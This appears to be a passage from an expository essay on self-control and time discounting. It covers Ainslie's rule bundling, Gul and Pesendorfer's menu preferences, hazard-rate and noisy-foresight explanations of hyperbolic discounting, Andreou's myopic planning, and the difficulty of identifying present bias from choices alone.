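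A person may also give up on one rule to protect other rules. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She could take this as a sign that she will fail with strangers and at school generally. To preserve her confidence elsewhere, she may decide that she just "can't talk in class" and stop trying, even though this means giving up a long-run benefit.

As evidence that people bargain with themselves in this way, Ainslie cites clinicians' observations that drinkers, dieters and smokers often lose much of their confidence in resisting later temptations after a single lapse. He would expect this if the rule depended on their predictions about themselves. Experimenters have also found that people sometimes become more patient when they choose for a whole series, but Ainslie concedes that the effects have not been dramatic with short series and small rewards.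 Constant discounting also fits the financial choices of about half of adults better than a hyperbola does. He presumes that these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate, which would make the finding consistent with his theory but is hard to check.

The theory also doesn't determine how many days the man will group together. In the example, a bundle of four days would not be enough, since the drinks would still be worth more, at 7.99 to 7.94. Ainslie thinks that suppression takes effort while resolve need not. The philosophers Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue in *Resolve is always effortful* that all resolve takes effort, and that the apparent exceptions are habits formed by past resolve. If they are right, the man who keeps his rule still needs effort to resist the drink after the bargain has made work the more valuable option.

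### Preferences over sets of options

Such a struggle may itself be part of what a person cares about. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) developed a model in which people have preferences over sets of options, called menus, as well as over the options themselves. In their opening example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger when she is hungry. She may therefore prefer a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food to one that serves both, even if she would order the vegetarian dish at either.

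In an ordinary model of choice, a menu is as good as the best thing on it, and an extra option can do no harm because she can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu A as:

U(A) = max over A of [u + v] − max over A of v

The function u ranks the options as she would without temptation, and v measures how tempting each one is. When choosing, she takes the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option she takes, so it is zero if she takes the most tempting one.

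Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend her evening exercising or watching television. For exercise, u is 10 and v is 0. For television, u is 4 and v is 8.

- With only exercise available, the menu is worth (10 + 0) − 0 = 10.
- With only television available, it is worth (4 + 8) − 8 = 4.
- With both available, television has the higher u + v, at 12 against 10, so she watches it. The menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4.

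She ranks exercise far above television, but when a television is in the room, she does better to watch it. Exercising with the set there would take 8 units of self-control and leave her with 2, while watching leaves her with 4. In the model, she is right both to say that she values exercise more and to watch television, though an observer may conclude that she is pursuing her goal badly. If she made a mistake, it was earlier, when she let the television into the room.

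She would give up to 6 units to have the television taken away. In the model, her morning and evening selves agree. In the morning she expects to watch television if it is there and thinks that will then be her best choice, but she would prefer it not to be there. In the evening she would say the same. Gul and Pesendorfer stress this difference from Strotz, whose agent binds herself because she will want something else later. They add that it makes welfare easier to judge. When someone takes away a temptation from Strotz's agent, her earlier self gains and her later self loses, whereas their own agent is simply better off.

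The model's predictions differ from those of present bias when television is less tempting. If v for television were 5, u + v would be 9, and she would exercise. The menu with both options would be worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than television alone but half as much as exercise alone. She would therefore pay to remove television from the menu even though she knows she will refuse it, whereas a present-biased agent who expected to refuse it would have no reason to pay.

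In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) used this difference to test the model. Laboratory participants did a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story. She asked them to rank menus with and without access to the story, then randomly decided which menu each person got. She could therefore observe people who had preferred not to have access to the story but were given it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as people with self-control costs would, and virtually all of them resisted the story, as they had expected to.

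The experiment shows that some people have preferences of this kind, although the people it identified were not behaving short-sightedly. The woman who gives in to the television is harder to identify, because she values having both options as much as having television alone, and a present-biased woman who foresaw her own weakness could rank the three menus in the same order. Only her ranking of other menus, containing temptations she can resist, would distinguish them.

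*Information and Temptation* (2023) reports more direct evidence that temptation need not involve inconsistency. Participants had claimed a bonus payment and could then find out whether this had reduced a donation to charity. The information could not help them make any later decision. Almost half ranked menus in a way that implied they were tempted by information they did not want, but only a small share of these participants made inconsistent choices over time. This finding about curiosity may not apply to behaviour such as neglecting a pension.

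Gul and Pesendorfer's central assumption, Set Betweenness, is also open to question. It requires that if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This follows if only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that it fails if temptations add up. Someone who can resist a cake or a bag of crisps on its own may give in when both are available, and would then rank the combined menu below a menu with only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the assumption rules out several plausible forms of temptation, and they propose weaker assumptions.

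People's rankings of menus can reflect false forecasts of their own behaviour as well as their goals, which further limits what can be learned about goals from menus. For example, a woman who wrongly expects to exercise without effort will see no point in getting rid of the television. Le Yaouanq, an economist who extended this kind of model to naive agents, found in an experiment that many people are at least partly naive in this way.

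### Aims that serve a present end

Another possibility is that the benefit comes from stating the long-run aim, and comes immediately. A man who says he wants to stop drinking gets sympathy for saying so. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences. Some conclude that when a person's words and conduct conflict, the conduct shows what she really wants.

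The economist Bryan Caplan argues that much, perhaps most, of what people say about self-control problems reflects a wish to give the socially approved answer. He imagines a drunk who has lost his wife and children. Suppose the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family. If he admits this, people will be horrified, but if he says he was a fool, they will pity him, and he can keep drinking either way. Caplan also proposes testing whether such people change their behaviour when given strong enough incentives.

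Scott Alexander replied in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, a 2009 essay on LessWrong. He used "the Cynic's Theory" for Caplan's position and "the Naive Theory" for the ordinary belief that people want to stop but fail. He had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but he came to doubt that the two theories really differed.

Alexander began by asking which part of the mind prefers the drink. It doesn't seem to be the conscious part. He had often browsed the internet when he meant to study, but he had never caught himself planning to deceive people about which he preferred. He had also tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. He observed that dieters don't generally eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and that they feel guilty if they do.

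A cynic can accept all this and say that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves. The drunk then sincerely believes that he would rather have his family back, because sincere belief makes the best signal. But Alexander thinks that this concession removes the disagreement, since both theories now hold that the conscious mind produces the words and the unconscious mind produces the behaviour. The Naive Theory describes this as unconscious forces taking over the man's actions, while the Cynic's describes it as his conscious mind sending out false reports about what he wants. The remaining question is which of the two preferences to call "real", and Alexander thinks that the term "revealed preferences" presupposes an answer by implying that a purchase reveals the real one.

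He sided with the Naive Theory because he thought only conscious minds can reason and respond to morality. That is a judgement about whose wishes should count, so someone with different values could accept his whole analysis and still side with the drunk's unconscious mind.

The argument works better against a cynic who thinks that people are lying than against one who thinks that they care about their self-image. The saver who spends a Sunday comparing pension plans in private is not trying to impress anyone else, but doing so may make her feel prudent that same day. Her private effort therefore shows that she means what she says, but not that she is working for her old age. Self-image is a good explanation if reading about pensions reliably leaves her content even when she has saved nothing more, and a poor one if she remains worried until money has moved into the account.

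In Alexander's example, a wealthy environmentalist belongs to several conservation groups and wants higher taxes to pay for their programmes, but she can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish. Her behaviour may not conflict with her goals. She may want exactly what she votes for, because a tax makes everyone contribute, while giving up one car has a negligible effect on the environment and a large one on her comfort. A naive observer would still say that she fails to live by her goals, and a cynic would say that she cares more about seeming green than being green.

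Other long-run aims are sincere but are only wishes. One reader of Alexander's essay explained his procrastination by saying he wanted to have done his homework but didn't want to be doing it. Both desires are real, and they don't contradict each other. Similarly, the saver may want to have saved, though she has never weighed the savings against the dinners and decided to give the dinners up. When she says "I want to save", her friends think she is stating an aim, but she is telling them how she would like things to turn out.

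A wish of this kind explains why someone never does her homework, but not why she does it at midnight. The same reader thought he behaved like the less clever of two hungry rats, each separated from its food by an electrified floor. The clever rat crosses at once, since it will have to cross eventually and waiting only adds hunger to the shock. The other waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would, then crosses. Both rats want food and dislike shocks, so they could have the same goals, which the waiting rat pursues badly.

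### Whether every act becomes rational

With so many structures to choose from, an observer could find one to suit any behaviour. Caplan, for example, had suggested that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unusual preferences. In the discussion under Alexander's essay, one reader took this to mean that someone who washes his hands repeatedly wants more certainty than most people that they are clean. Another objected that a sufferer may need to lock a door exactly nine times and be very distressed if he locks it eleven times, although eleven should make him at least as certain. Others defended the certainty account by citing research on how such people distrust their memories. But even if that account failed, its defender could still say that the sufferer wants things to happen a particular number of times. One reader remarked that someone could describe a willow in the same way,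 as preferring to lean with the wind.

The problem affects careful models too. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, consider a woman who always keeps both candy and apples in the house. Gul and Pesendorfer would infer that she could not be better off with apples alone, because she could have chosen that and did not. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that she might be happier without candy but hate to get rid of it, because that would mean admitting she is too weak to resist. Or she might naively expect that the candy won't bother her. Only the first description makes her fully rational, but in simple settings her choices are the same under both. They also prove more generally that one can reconcile any pattern of choices with perfect rationality.

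The best reply is to give up the claim that every act is rational and defend specific descriptions that could turn out to be false. Constant discounting would be false of anyone whose ranking reversed just because time had passed. Set Betweenness would be false of someone who could resist the cake or the crisps but not both. Toussaert's participants could have ranked their menus differently or given in to the story. Ainslie's theory would be hard to defend if people never became more patient when making a whole series of choices at once. An appeal to self-image is the hardest of these to refute, and it explains little until someone specifies which image the person wants and what else would satisfy her.

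Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a standard for deciding when such a description is worth having. They imagine a gambler who bets on tails after three heads because she thinks tails is due. An economist could describe her as rational by supposing she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. But he would have to see how she bet after each new sequence to learn what else she enjoyed, whereas someone who attributes the mistake to her can predict her bets. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that in many other cases economists are right to find a rational motive where others see an error, because the motive is psychologically more believable and more likely to hold in new situations.

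The same standard applies to the saver. An observer who says that she likes eating out on the first of the month cannot predict what she will do if her employer moves payday to the fifteenth. An observer who says that the restaurant across the street tempts her can predict that she will save more in a month when the restaurant is closed for repairs.

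## The view that foresight and trust in the future are limited

The saver may spend her pay even if she has self-control and cares exactly as much about her comfort at seventy as about her comfort today, so that her β and δ are both 1. She may doubt that the pension fund will ever pay her, or have only a vague idea of what she will need. Her spending then looks like discounting, but it comes from her beliefs about the future. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, call this as-if discounting.

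### A promise that may fail

Doubt about whether delayed rewards will arrive can lead to exactly the same choices as present bias. An agent might not discount at all but think that anything delayed, whether by a day or a month, has a 30 per cent chance of never arriving. If she is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she takes the $100, because the $110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = $77 to her on average. When both sums are delayed, say $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she applies the same doubt to each. They are then worth $70 and $77 to her, so she takes the $110. The agent with a β of 0.7 values these sums in the same way, and today the two agents would make the same choice between any two sums at any two dates.

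The doubter and the biased agent choose differently on the thirtieth day if the payer has proved reliable by then, for example by paying several other debts on the promised dates. The doubter now expects to get the $110 if she waits one more day, so she waits. The biased agent expects to get it too, but she still values tomorrow's $110 at $77, so she takes the $100. If nothing has reassured the doubter, she also takes the $100, and their choices still match.

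Gabaix and Laibson consider outside risk easier to detect than imprecise foresight or a real preference for the present, because a researcher can ask the agent how likely she thinks a payment is to arrive. They add that experience can weaken or strengthen such doubts. For example, a merchant may learn that a customer always pays or that he never does.

### Dangers that grow with delay

A flat 30 per cent risk is unusual, since most dangers grow with time. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them first. The hazard rate is the chance per day that the crows come, given that they have not come yet. If it is constant at r, the berries survive until day T with probability e^(−rT). The bird should multiply their value by that probability, which is exponential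 discounting.

The result changes if the hazard rate is constant but the agent doesn't know what it is. Suppose half of all pension funds never fail, and the other half have a 50 per cent chance of collapsing each year. A saver who doesn't know which kind she has will give a payment due in one year a 75 per cent chance of arriving, and a payment due in two years a 62.5 per cent chance. The first year of delay removes a quarter of the payment's value, but the second removes only a sixth of what remains, because a fund that has survived a year is more likely to be sound.

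Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what happens when the hazard rate λ (lambda) could be any positive number, with low rates more likely than high ones. If λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight on a benefit at delay t is the average of e^(−λt) over all the possible rates. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the formula, which takes two steps to solve:

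weight = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ, taken from 0 to infinity

= (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the hyperbola that Ainslie used, except that k is now the average hazard rate instead of a measure of impatience. If k is 0.1 per year, a benefit thirty years away has a weight of 0.25. An agent who knew that the hazard rate was 0.1 per year would give it a weight of only 0.05.

Sozou's result explains why people might answer a questionnaire as hyperbolic discounters do, but not why they break their plans. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. Today the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $92 to her. She also prefers $110 in 31 days, worth 15.3 to her today, to $100 in 30 days, worth 14.3. If both sums are still on offer on the thirtieth day, she has learned that the danger of losing them is probably small. Her average estimate of the hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to about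 0.03, so $110 tomorrow is now worth $107 to her, and she keeps to her plan.

Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection with an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes they tend to put it off. A taxpayer might hope that her brother-in-law, an accountant, will do her return for her. As the weeks pass and he doesn't offer, she should think his help less likely and become more determined to finish on 1 April. Sozou's theory therefore predicts the opposite of what people do. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that what matters is whether the agent measures time from a moving present or by the calendar, not the shape of the curve. Strotz drew the same distinction with his birthday champagne.

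Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that the agent doesn't know *when* a benefit will arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raspberries are worth 10 to the blackbird and should ripen on day 10, while blackberries are worth 13 and should ripen on day 15. The bird can watch only one bush. The hazard rate for crows is 0.1 per day, and at the start each kind of berry has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any given earlier day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives the raspberries an initial value of 5.0 and the blackberries 5.8, so the bird prefers the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 10, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 9.1, so it prefers the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' appeal came from their chance of ripening early, which has dropped from 75 to 50 per cent.

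This is a real preference reversal, and the bird gains from it. The model suits benefits that could come at any time, such as a job offer or a first sale, better than it suits a pension, which starts on a known date.

Some evidence suggests that people's trust declines along the curve Sozou assumed. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides his hypothesis into two assumptions. The first is that people's estimate of the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its expected value, so dislike of waiting plays no part. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues confirmed the first assumption and found that people whose trust fell faster discounted more steeply. This correlation gives the second assumption some support but does not establish it, since impatient people may also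 be more suspicious of promises.

### Seeing the future imprecisely

Someone who trusts the pension fund completely may still not know what a pension will be worth to her. The idea that people see distant pleasures poorly is old. Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Pigou's evidence was that past pleasures seem to shrink with distance in the same way, which impatience cannot explain.

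Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead and thinks it is small. By the time she realises that it is large, she can't avoid it. Nobody would conclude that she cared less about the damage because it was in the future.

In their model, the agent is perfectly patient and wants to know the value u of an event t periods away. She imagines the event and gets a signal, which is u plus some random noise. The noise is zero on average, but its variance grows with distance and equals n·t. She also knows what events of this kind are usually like. Their values have a mean of m and a variance of p, which together make up her prior. If the values and the noise both follow a normal distribution, her best estimate is:

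estimate = m + [p / (p + n·t)] · (signal − m)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in her signals that comes from real differences between events. When the event is close, the share is near 1, and she believes what she imagines. When the event is far off, most of the variation is noise, so she stays close to the average for events of that kind. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p turns it into 1/(1 + at), where a is n/p, the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. If m is zero, the noise cancels out on average and leaves:

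average estimate = u / (1 + at)

The patient agent therefore behaves on average as if she discounted hyperbolically. Gabaix and Laibson apply the general formula to the pothole. The driver would lose 4 by hitting it and 2 by swerving. The average loss from a pothole is 1, with a variance of 1, and the noise at this distance has a variance of 9. Her average estimate of the loss is 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3, so she drives straight on and loses 4.

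The shrinkage is towards the average value, which is zero only in special cases. Suppose a traveller's trips to Philadelphia are worth 1 on average, but a trip in January is worth only 0.5. The further away the January trip is, the better it looks, because she judges it more like a typical trip. No ordinary discount function makes a pleasure look more valuable the further away it is. Gabaix and Laibson expect this effect to be uncommon, partly because good and bad events are both frequent, so the average is often near zero.

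The shape of the curve depends on how the noise grows. If the agent sees the present clearly and every future date equally badly, the result is the β formula with a δ of 1. For example, β is 0.7 if the variance of the noise is three-sevenths of the variance of the prior. Gabaix and Laibson also reach this formula by assuming that a future event has N features and the agent thinks through only n of them. Her estimate then reflects only n/N of the true value. A saver who considers seven of the ten things that matter in old age will, on average, act as if β were 0.7.

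The difference matters for the saver's promise to start next month. If the noise grows steadily over thirty years, she can picture next month's sacrifice nearly as clearly as today's, but her old age only vaguely. Saving next month then looks about as unattractive as saving now, so she has no reason to promise it. Her promise makes sense if her foresight loses most of its precision within the first month, so that going without restaurant meals next month is as hard to picture as being seventy.

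### What imprecise foresight predicts

The agent with noisy foresight can reverse her preferences. The table compares the choices she makes on average with those of the other agents. Each dollar in the table stands for a unit of enjoyment, because she can read the sum on a banknote but has to imagine the pleasure it will bring.

| Agent | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Same choice on day 30 |
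|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, β = 0.7 | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| Doubts a payer who then proves reliable | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| Faces an unknown hazard, k = 0.2 per day | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| Has noisy foresight, a = 0.2 per day | $100 | $110 | $100 |

On the thirtieth day, the agent with noisy foresight sees today's 100 clearly and estimates tomorrow's 110 at 92, so she takes the 100, as the present-biased agent does. But unlike a present-biased agent who foresees her own choices, she does not want to bind herself beforehand. She expects to know more on day 30 than she does earlier, so she wants to keep both options open. An outsider who knew the true values could predict that she would switch, but she would not switch if she knew them herself. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this might explain why markets offer few products whose only purpose is to bind the buyer.

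They also predict that people will be more patient in matters they know well. They cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second when choosing between abstract options on a screen, but hardly discounted them at all when the screen showed a similar problem as a search for food. A fixed taste for early rewards would not vary so much between two versions of one task. They also cite a study in which older workers learned how American state pensions rise when people delay retirement, and their labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. This is weaker evidence, since a present-biased worker would also respond to learning that waiting pays more than she had thought.

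Experience should therefore help to tell the explanations apart. It doesn't change a real preference for the present, though it may teach a present-biased agent to restrict her own future choices. An agent with noisy foresight becomes more patient with experience, but it doesn't make her want to restrict her choices. Retirement is a poor test of this because most people retire only once, and by the time a saver knows what it is like to be seventy without money, it is too late to save. She could learn from her parents or neighbours instead, if their lives are enough like hers.

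### Planning only part of the way

People may also look ahead less when a goal is distant, because looking ahead takes effort. Ott, Marković and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (2020) with a game that 89 people each played 60 times. On each of a game's 15 turns, the computer offered the player an A-point, a B-point, or a swap of one kind of point for the other, and the player accepted or declined. Finishing with at least ten points of one kind earned 5 cents, and at least ten of each earned 10 cents. Players could keep their two totals level, which gave them a better chance of winning both prizes but risked winning neither, or secure one prize first.

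The best choice depends on the player's points and the number of turns left. A computer can find it by working backwards from the last turn, but a person at the start of the game faces more than 260 million possible sequences of offers. Early in the game, players missed the best choice 42 per cent of the time on average, when choosing at random between the two options would have missed it about 50 per cent of the time. By the end they played almost perfectly. Ott and colleagues' analysis suggests that players followed a standing preference for pursuing one prize or both while the end was far off, and began to calculate as it came closer.

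Impatience is an unlikely explanation, because players won money only at the end of a game, little more than a minute away. For the same reason, nobody was choosing a smaller, sooner reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about short-sighted behaviour. The early departures seem to have reduced earnings very little, since their frequency varied widely between players but nearly everyone earned a bonus close to the average of €3.88. A saver who puts off thinking about her pension until she is sixty is planning in a similar way, but she loses more money by it, because the earliest savings have the longest time to grow.

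Planning far ahead is also less useful when unexpected bills often disrupt plans. Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity*, simulated an agent who starts a plan with a stock of resources. At each step, either the reward for finishing grows or a shock uses up some of the stock, and the agent gets nothing if the stock runs out. When shocks came 5 per cent of the time, the best plan was the longest available, 1,000 steps, even for an agent who started with little. When they came 30 per cent of the time, the best length fell to about 570 steps for a well-stocked agent and 270 for a poorly stocked one.

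Participants in a farming game chose between crops that differed in risk and in how soon they paid. Expenses rarely went over budget in calm periods, but they did about a third of the time in volatile ones. Players' choices became more short-term when they faced shocks and more long-term when they did not. Unpredictable shocks shortened their time horizons more than predictable ones did.

Mitra and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why poorer people often seem more focused on the present. They doubt that fear of an early death explains much, citing an estimate from 53 countries that the risk of dying accounts for only 0.13 per cent of discounting. Their game shows that people can adapt sensibly to precarity, but it doesn't measure how much short-sighted behaviour outside the laboratory arises this way. The saver has a steady income, but she may face sudden bills for an old boiler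 or bad teeth. If she can't touch her pension until she is old, keeping her money out of it may be prudent. But she would then have good reason to build up cash, and no obvious reason to spend her whole pay on restaurant meals.

### Making plans without looking ahead

The saver's monthly promise may involve no forecast. In *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes people who form an intention without considering whether they will be able to carry it out, or have reason to, when the time comes. In her example, someone intends to finish writing a paper tomorrow, although she would realise with a moment's thought that she will spend the day on urgent chores. She hasn't thought about whether she will have time for both, so she holds no false belief about it. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive agent, by contrast, makes a prediction and gets it wrong.

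Andreou also distinguishes myopic planning from discounting. A myopic planner may give a future good its full weight but not think about the circumstances in which she will have to act. Andreou argues that myopic planning can be rational, but takes no position on whether discounting is.

Her argument relies on an agent who forms beliefs sparingly and predicts her own future choices only when her goals require it. Suppose this agent is about to put money into a bond fund. If the fund charges a large penalty for withdrawals within six months, she needs to consider whether she is likely to want the money back by then. If she can withdraw at any time without a penalty, thinking about this would be a waste of effort.

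Andreou applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She will be paid before the time for drinking comes, and she need not drink to keep the money. Many philosophers think that drinking would be irrational, and conclude that a rational agent would foresee that she won't drink and so could not form the intention. Andreou replies that the intention benefits the agent whether or not she carries it out. She therefore doesn't need to predict what she will do, and if she makes no prediction, nothing prevents her from intending to drink.

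An obvious objection is that intending to do something means believing that one will do it. Andreou answers with Michael Bratman's example of an absent-minded man who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but admits that he may well forget. She accepts that people can't intend to do what they are sure they won't do. She also accepts that her argument may not work for people who always keep the correct theory of rationality in mind, since they would know at once that they won't drink.

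Andreou also gives more ordinary examples. She often intends to watch a single television programme before bed and doesn't ask herself whether she will get up from the couch afterwards. If she has no early start the next day, it hardly matters. Once, while waiting anxiously for a bus she might have missed, she swore to leave more time before important appointments. Making the resolution did no harm, even if she later broke it.

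The saver's promise is different because it may make her comfortable with spending this month's pay. If her plan to start next month is the reason she isn't saving now, it matters a great deal whether she will keep it. By Andreou's own standard, her goals then require her to predict whether she will. Her planning is harmless only if she would have spent the money anyway.

### Whether such agents are irrational

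Most of these agents are instrumentally rational, since they act sensibly on what they believe. The doubter takes the $100 because she expects to get more that way. The driver made the best choice for someone who could not see the pothole properly. Gabaix and Laibson stress that their agent draws the correct statistical inference from what she can see, and that she may be right to think less about distant events when these take more effort to imagine. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* argues that, for an agent who cannot be sure of her own future discount rates, hyperbolic discounting can be rational and exponential discounting irrational. Mitra and colleagues see no need to appeal to irrationality to explain present bias among the poor.

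The contrary answer is that the agent's beliefs are at fault, or the way she formed them. Someone may, for example, still distrust a fund that has paid every pensioner on time for fifty years. Gabaix and Laibson also allow for errors. Their agent may use what she enjoys today to predict what she will enjoy later. This is reasonable if her tastes last, but she will rely on it too heavily if she overestimates how long they last. Story and colleagues would call any form of discounting suboptimal for a person if it causes her distress or impairs her life, even if she learned it from experience or inherited it through evolution.

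Dasgupta and Maskin's theory supports both answers. They think evolution gave animals and people urges that lead to the right choice in typical situations but can mislead them when the timing of a reward is unusual. Agents who take steps in advance to resist an urge are treating it as an error. Pigeons in laboratories, for example, learn to commit themselves to waiting for the larger reward, and people put their Christmas money into accounts they cannot easily draw on.

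Gabaix and Laibson combine the two answers. They regard the driver as rational, but they don't take her choice as a guide to what is good for her, because she would have swerved if she had seen the pothole clearly. By the same reasoning, a saver with a hazy picture of old age has more patient goals than her spending suggests, and better information would help her pursue them. This defence of the saver is strongest when she is young and knows little about pensions. If she is fifty and has left twenty annual pension statements unopened, her picture is hazy partly because she has not looked, and she would also need a reason for that.

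## The view that choices alone cannot decide

Even a complete record of the saver's choices might not show whether she pursues a patient goal badly or a different goal well. Economists call this a problem of identification. Data identify an explanation if an unlimited amount of them would single it out. Weighing two boxes together, however many times, cannot show how much each one weighs.

In some cases, though not all, an observer can tell the agents apart just by waiting. The agent who distrusted delayed payments began to choose differently from the one with a β of 0.7 once the payer had proved reliable.

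### Well-being that depends on the options

Imagine someone who always chooses cake when the alternative is a painful early death. Nearly everyone would infer that she is better off with the cake. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that this inference needs an assumption that none of her choices can confirm. Suppose that her well-being depends on what she could have had as well as on what she gets, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and that she ranks three situations from best to worst:

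- death, when it is the only option
- cake, when she could have had either
- death, when she could have had either

She chooses cake over death whenever she has a choice, although an unavoidable death would suit her best. Offering her a choice between menus doesn't reveal this. If she can pick either "death only" or "death or cake", she can still get cake, so death is avoidable. She picks the menu with cake and eats it.

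Common sense rules this out for anyone, but her behaviour does not. Kőszegi and Rabin's proof that any pattern of choices is consistent with perfect rationality therefore holds whatever anyone claims about which circumstances make the person better off.

The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Someone who always shares with others may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. People who move to a wealthier neighbourhood may become less happy because their new neighbours are richer. They may have wrongly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours, or they may have foreseen the envy but disliked even more the thought of letting it decide where they live. Only the first explanation involves a mistake, but the decision to move is consistent with both.

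The saver's case can be just as ambiguous. Suppose her employer offers to pay part of her wages into an account she cannot touch, and she declines and spends the money. Like the woman who always keeps candy in the house, she may naively expect to manage without help, or she may hate to sign a form that admits her weakness. Either way, she might have been better off if the employer had put the money away without asking. Her refusal does not show which explanation is right, but a small bet on whether she will save might, since only the naive saver expects to.

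### Completing a task before a deadline

Some researchers have classified people who file their tax returns on the last day as procrastinators. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked what an observer can learn about a person's β and δ from seeing only when that person completes a task.

In the model, an agent can do a task on any day up to a deadline, and there may be a penalty for missing it. Each day she learns what doing the task that day would be worth to her, which can be negative if the task is unpleasant. These payoffs are drawn independently from a single distribution, which she knows but an outside observer does not. She does the task on the first day its payoff exceeds the value she places on waiting. The observer knows the exact probability that she does the task each day if she hasn't done it yet, as though he had watched her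 in the same position infinitely many times.

As the deadline approaches, fewer days remain on which a good payoff could turn up, so the value of waiting never rises and the probability of doing the task never falls. This is true for any β and δ, whether or not the agent foresees her own choices. A rush before the deadline is therefore not evidence of present bias, since a consistent agent may also wait for a better day and run out of time.

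It also follows that the agent never wants an earlier deadline, even if she knows that she procrastinates. If the task is always unpleasant, an extra day lets her do nothing on the first day and then face the same series of choices as under the shorter deadline. The unpleasantness then comes a day later, so it weighs no more than before. If the task is always pleasant, she worries that her later selves will settle for too little, and more time makes them choosier.

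This result depends on the days being alike. Heidhues and Strack give a counterexample in which a sophisticated agent with a β of 1/2 must do a task that costs 0.9 on the first day, 1 on the second and 1.5 on the third. If the deadline is the second day, she waits until then, and on the first day she counts the task as a cost of 0.5. If the deadline is the third day, she waits until the third day, because on the second day a cost of 1.5 a day later counts as only 0.75. That cost also counts as 0.75 on the first day, so she prefers the earlier deadline. Researchers have treated students who set themselves early deadlines as procrastinators who know their own weakness. On Heidhues and Strack's account, these students must either expect their days to differ or have preferences that the β formula does not describe.

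The main result is that the dates give no information about β or δ. For any series of daily probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls, and any β and δ above 0 and no greater than 1, some distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated agent produce exactly that series, whatever the penalty. The same is true of a fully naive agent if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for missing the deadline. The proofs do not cover partly naive agents.

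A two-day example with invented numbers shows why. Someone has to do a chore today or tomorrow, and its unpleasantness each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. She expects an average of 5 tomorrow. If her β is 1, she does the chore today when its unpleasantness is below 5, which happens half the time. If her β is 0.7, tomorrow's average counts as only 3.5, so she does it today 35 per cent of the time. But suppose instead that each day is equally likely to be easy, at 2, or hard, at 8. Tomorrow's average is still 5, so with a β of 0.7 she does the chore today if today is easy, which is again half the time. An observer who sees only that she does it today half the time could explain this by a β of 1 with unpleasantness spread evenly from 0 to 10, or by a β of 0.7 with days that are either easy or hard.

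Researchers usually get an answer by assuming a shape for the distribution, such as the normal distribution. Heidhues and Strack tested how much this assumption matters with an agent whose β and δ are both 1. She has five days to do a compulsory task, and the payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Her probability of doing it rises from 26 per cent on the first day to 30, 38, 50 and finally 100. The observer knows these probabilities, δ, and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. His only error is to assume the wrong shape for their distribution. The table gives the best-fitting β for each assumed shape.

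| Assumed shape of the distribution | Estimated β if he assumes she is sophisticated | Estimated β if he assumes she is naive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| Logistic | 0.7605 | 0.7565 |
| Extreme value | 0.570 | 0.561 |

The true β is 1 in every case. The normal distribution fits so well that an observer with ordinary, noisy data would have no reason to doubt it. If he picked the model with the smallest squared error, he would conclude that a perfectly consistent woman was naive, with a β of 0.817, a plausible value given published estimates.

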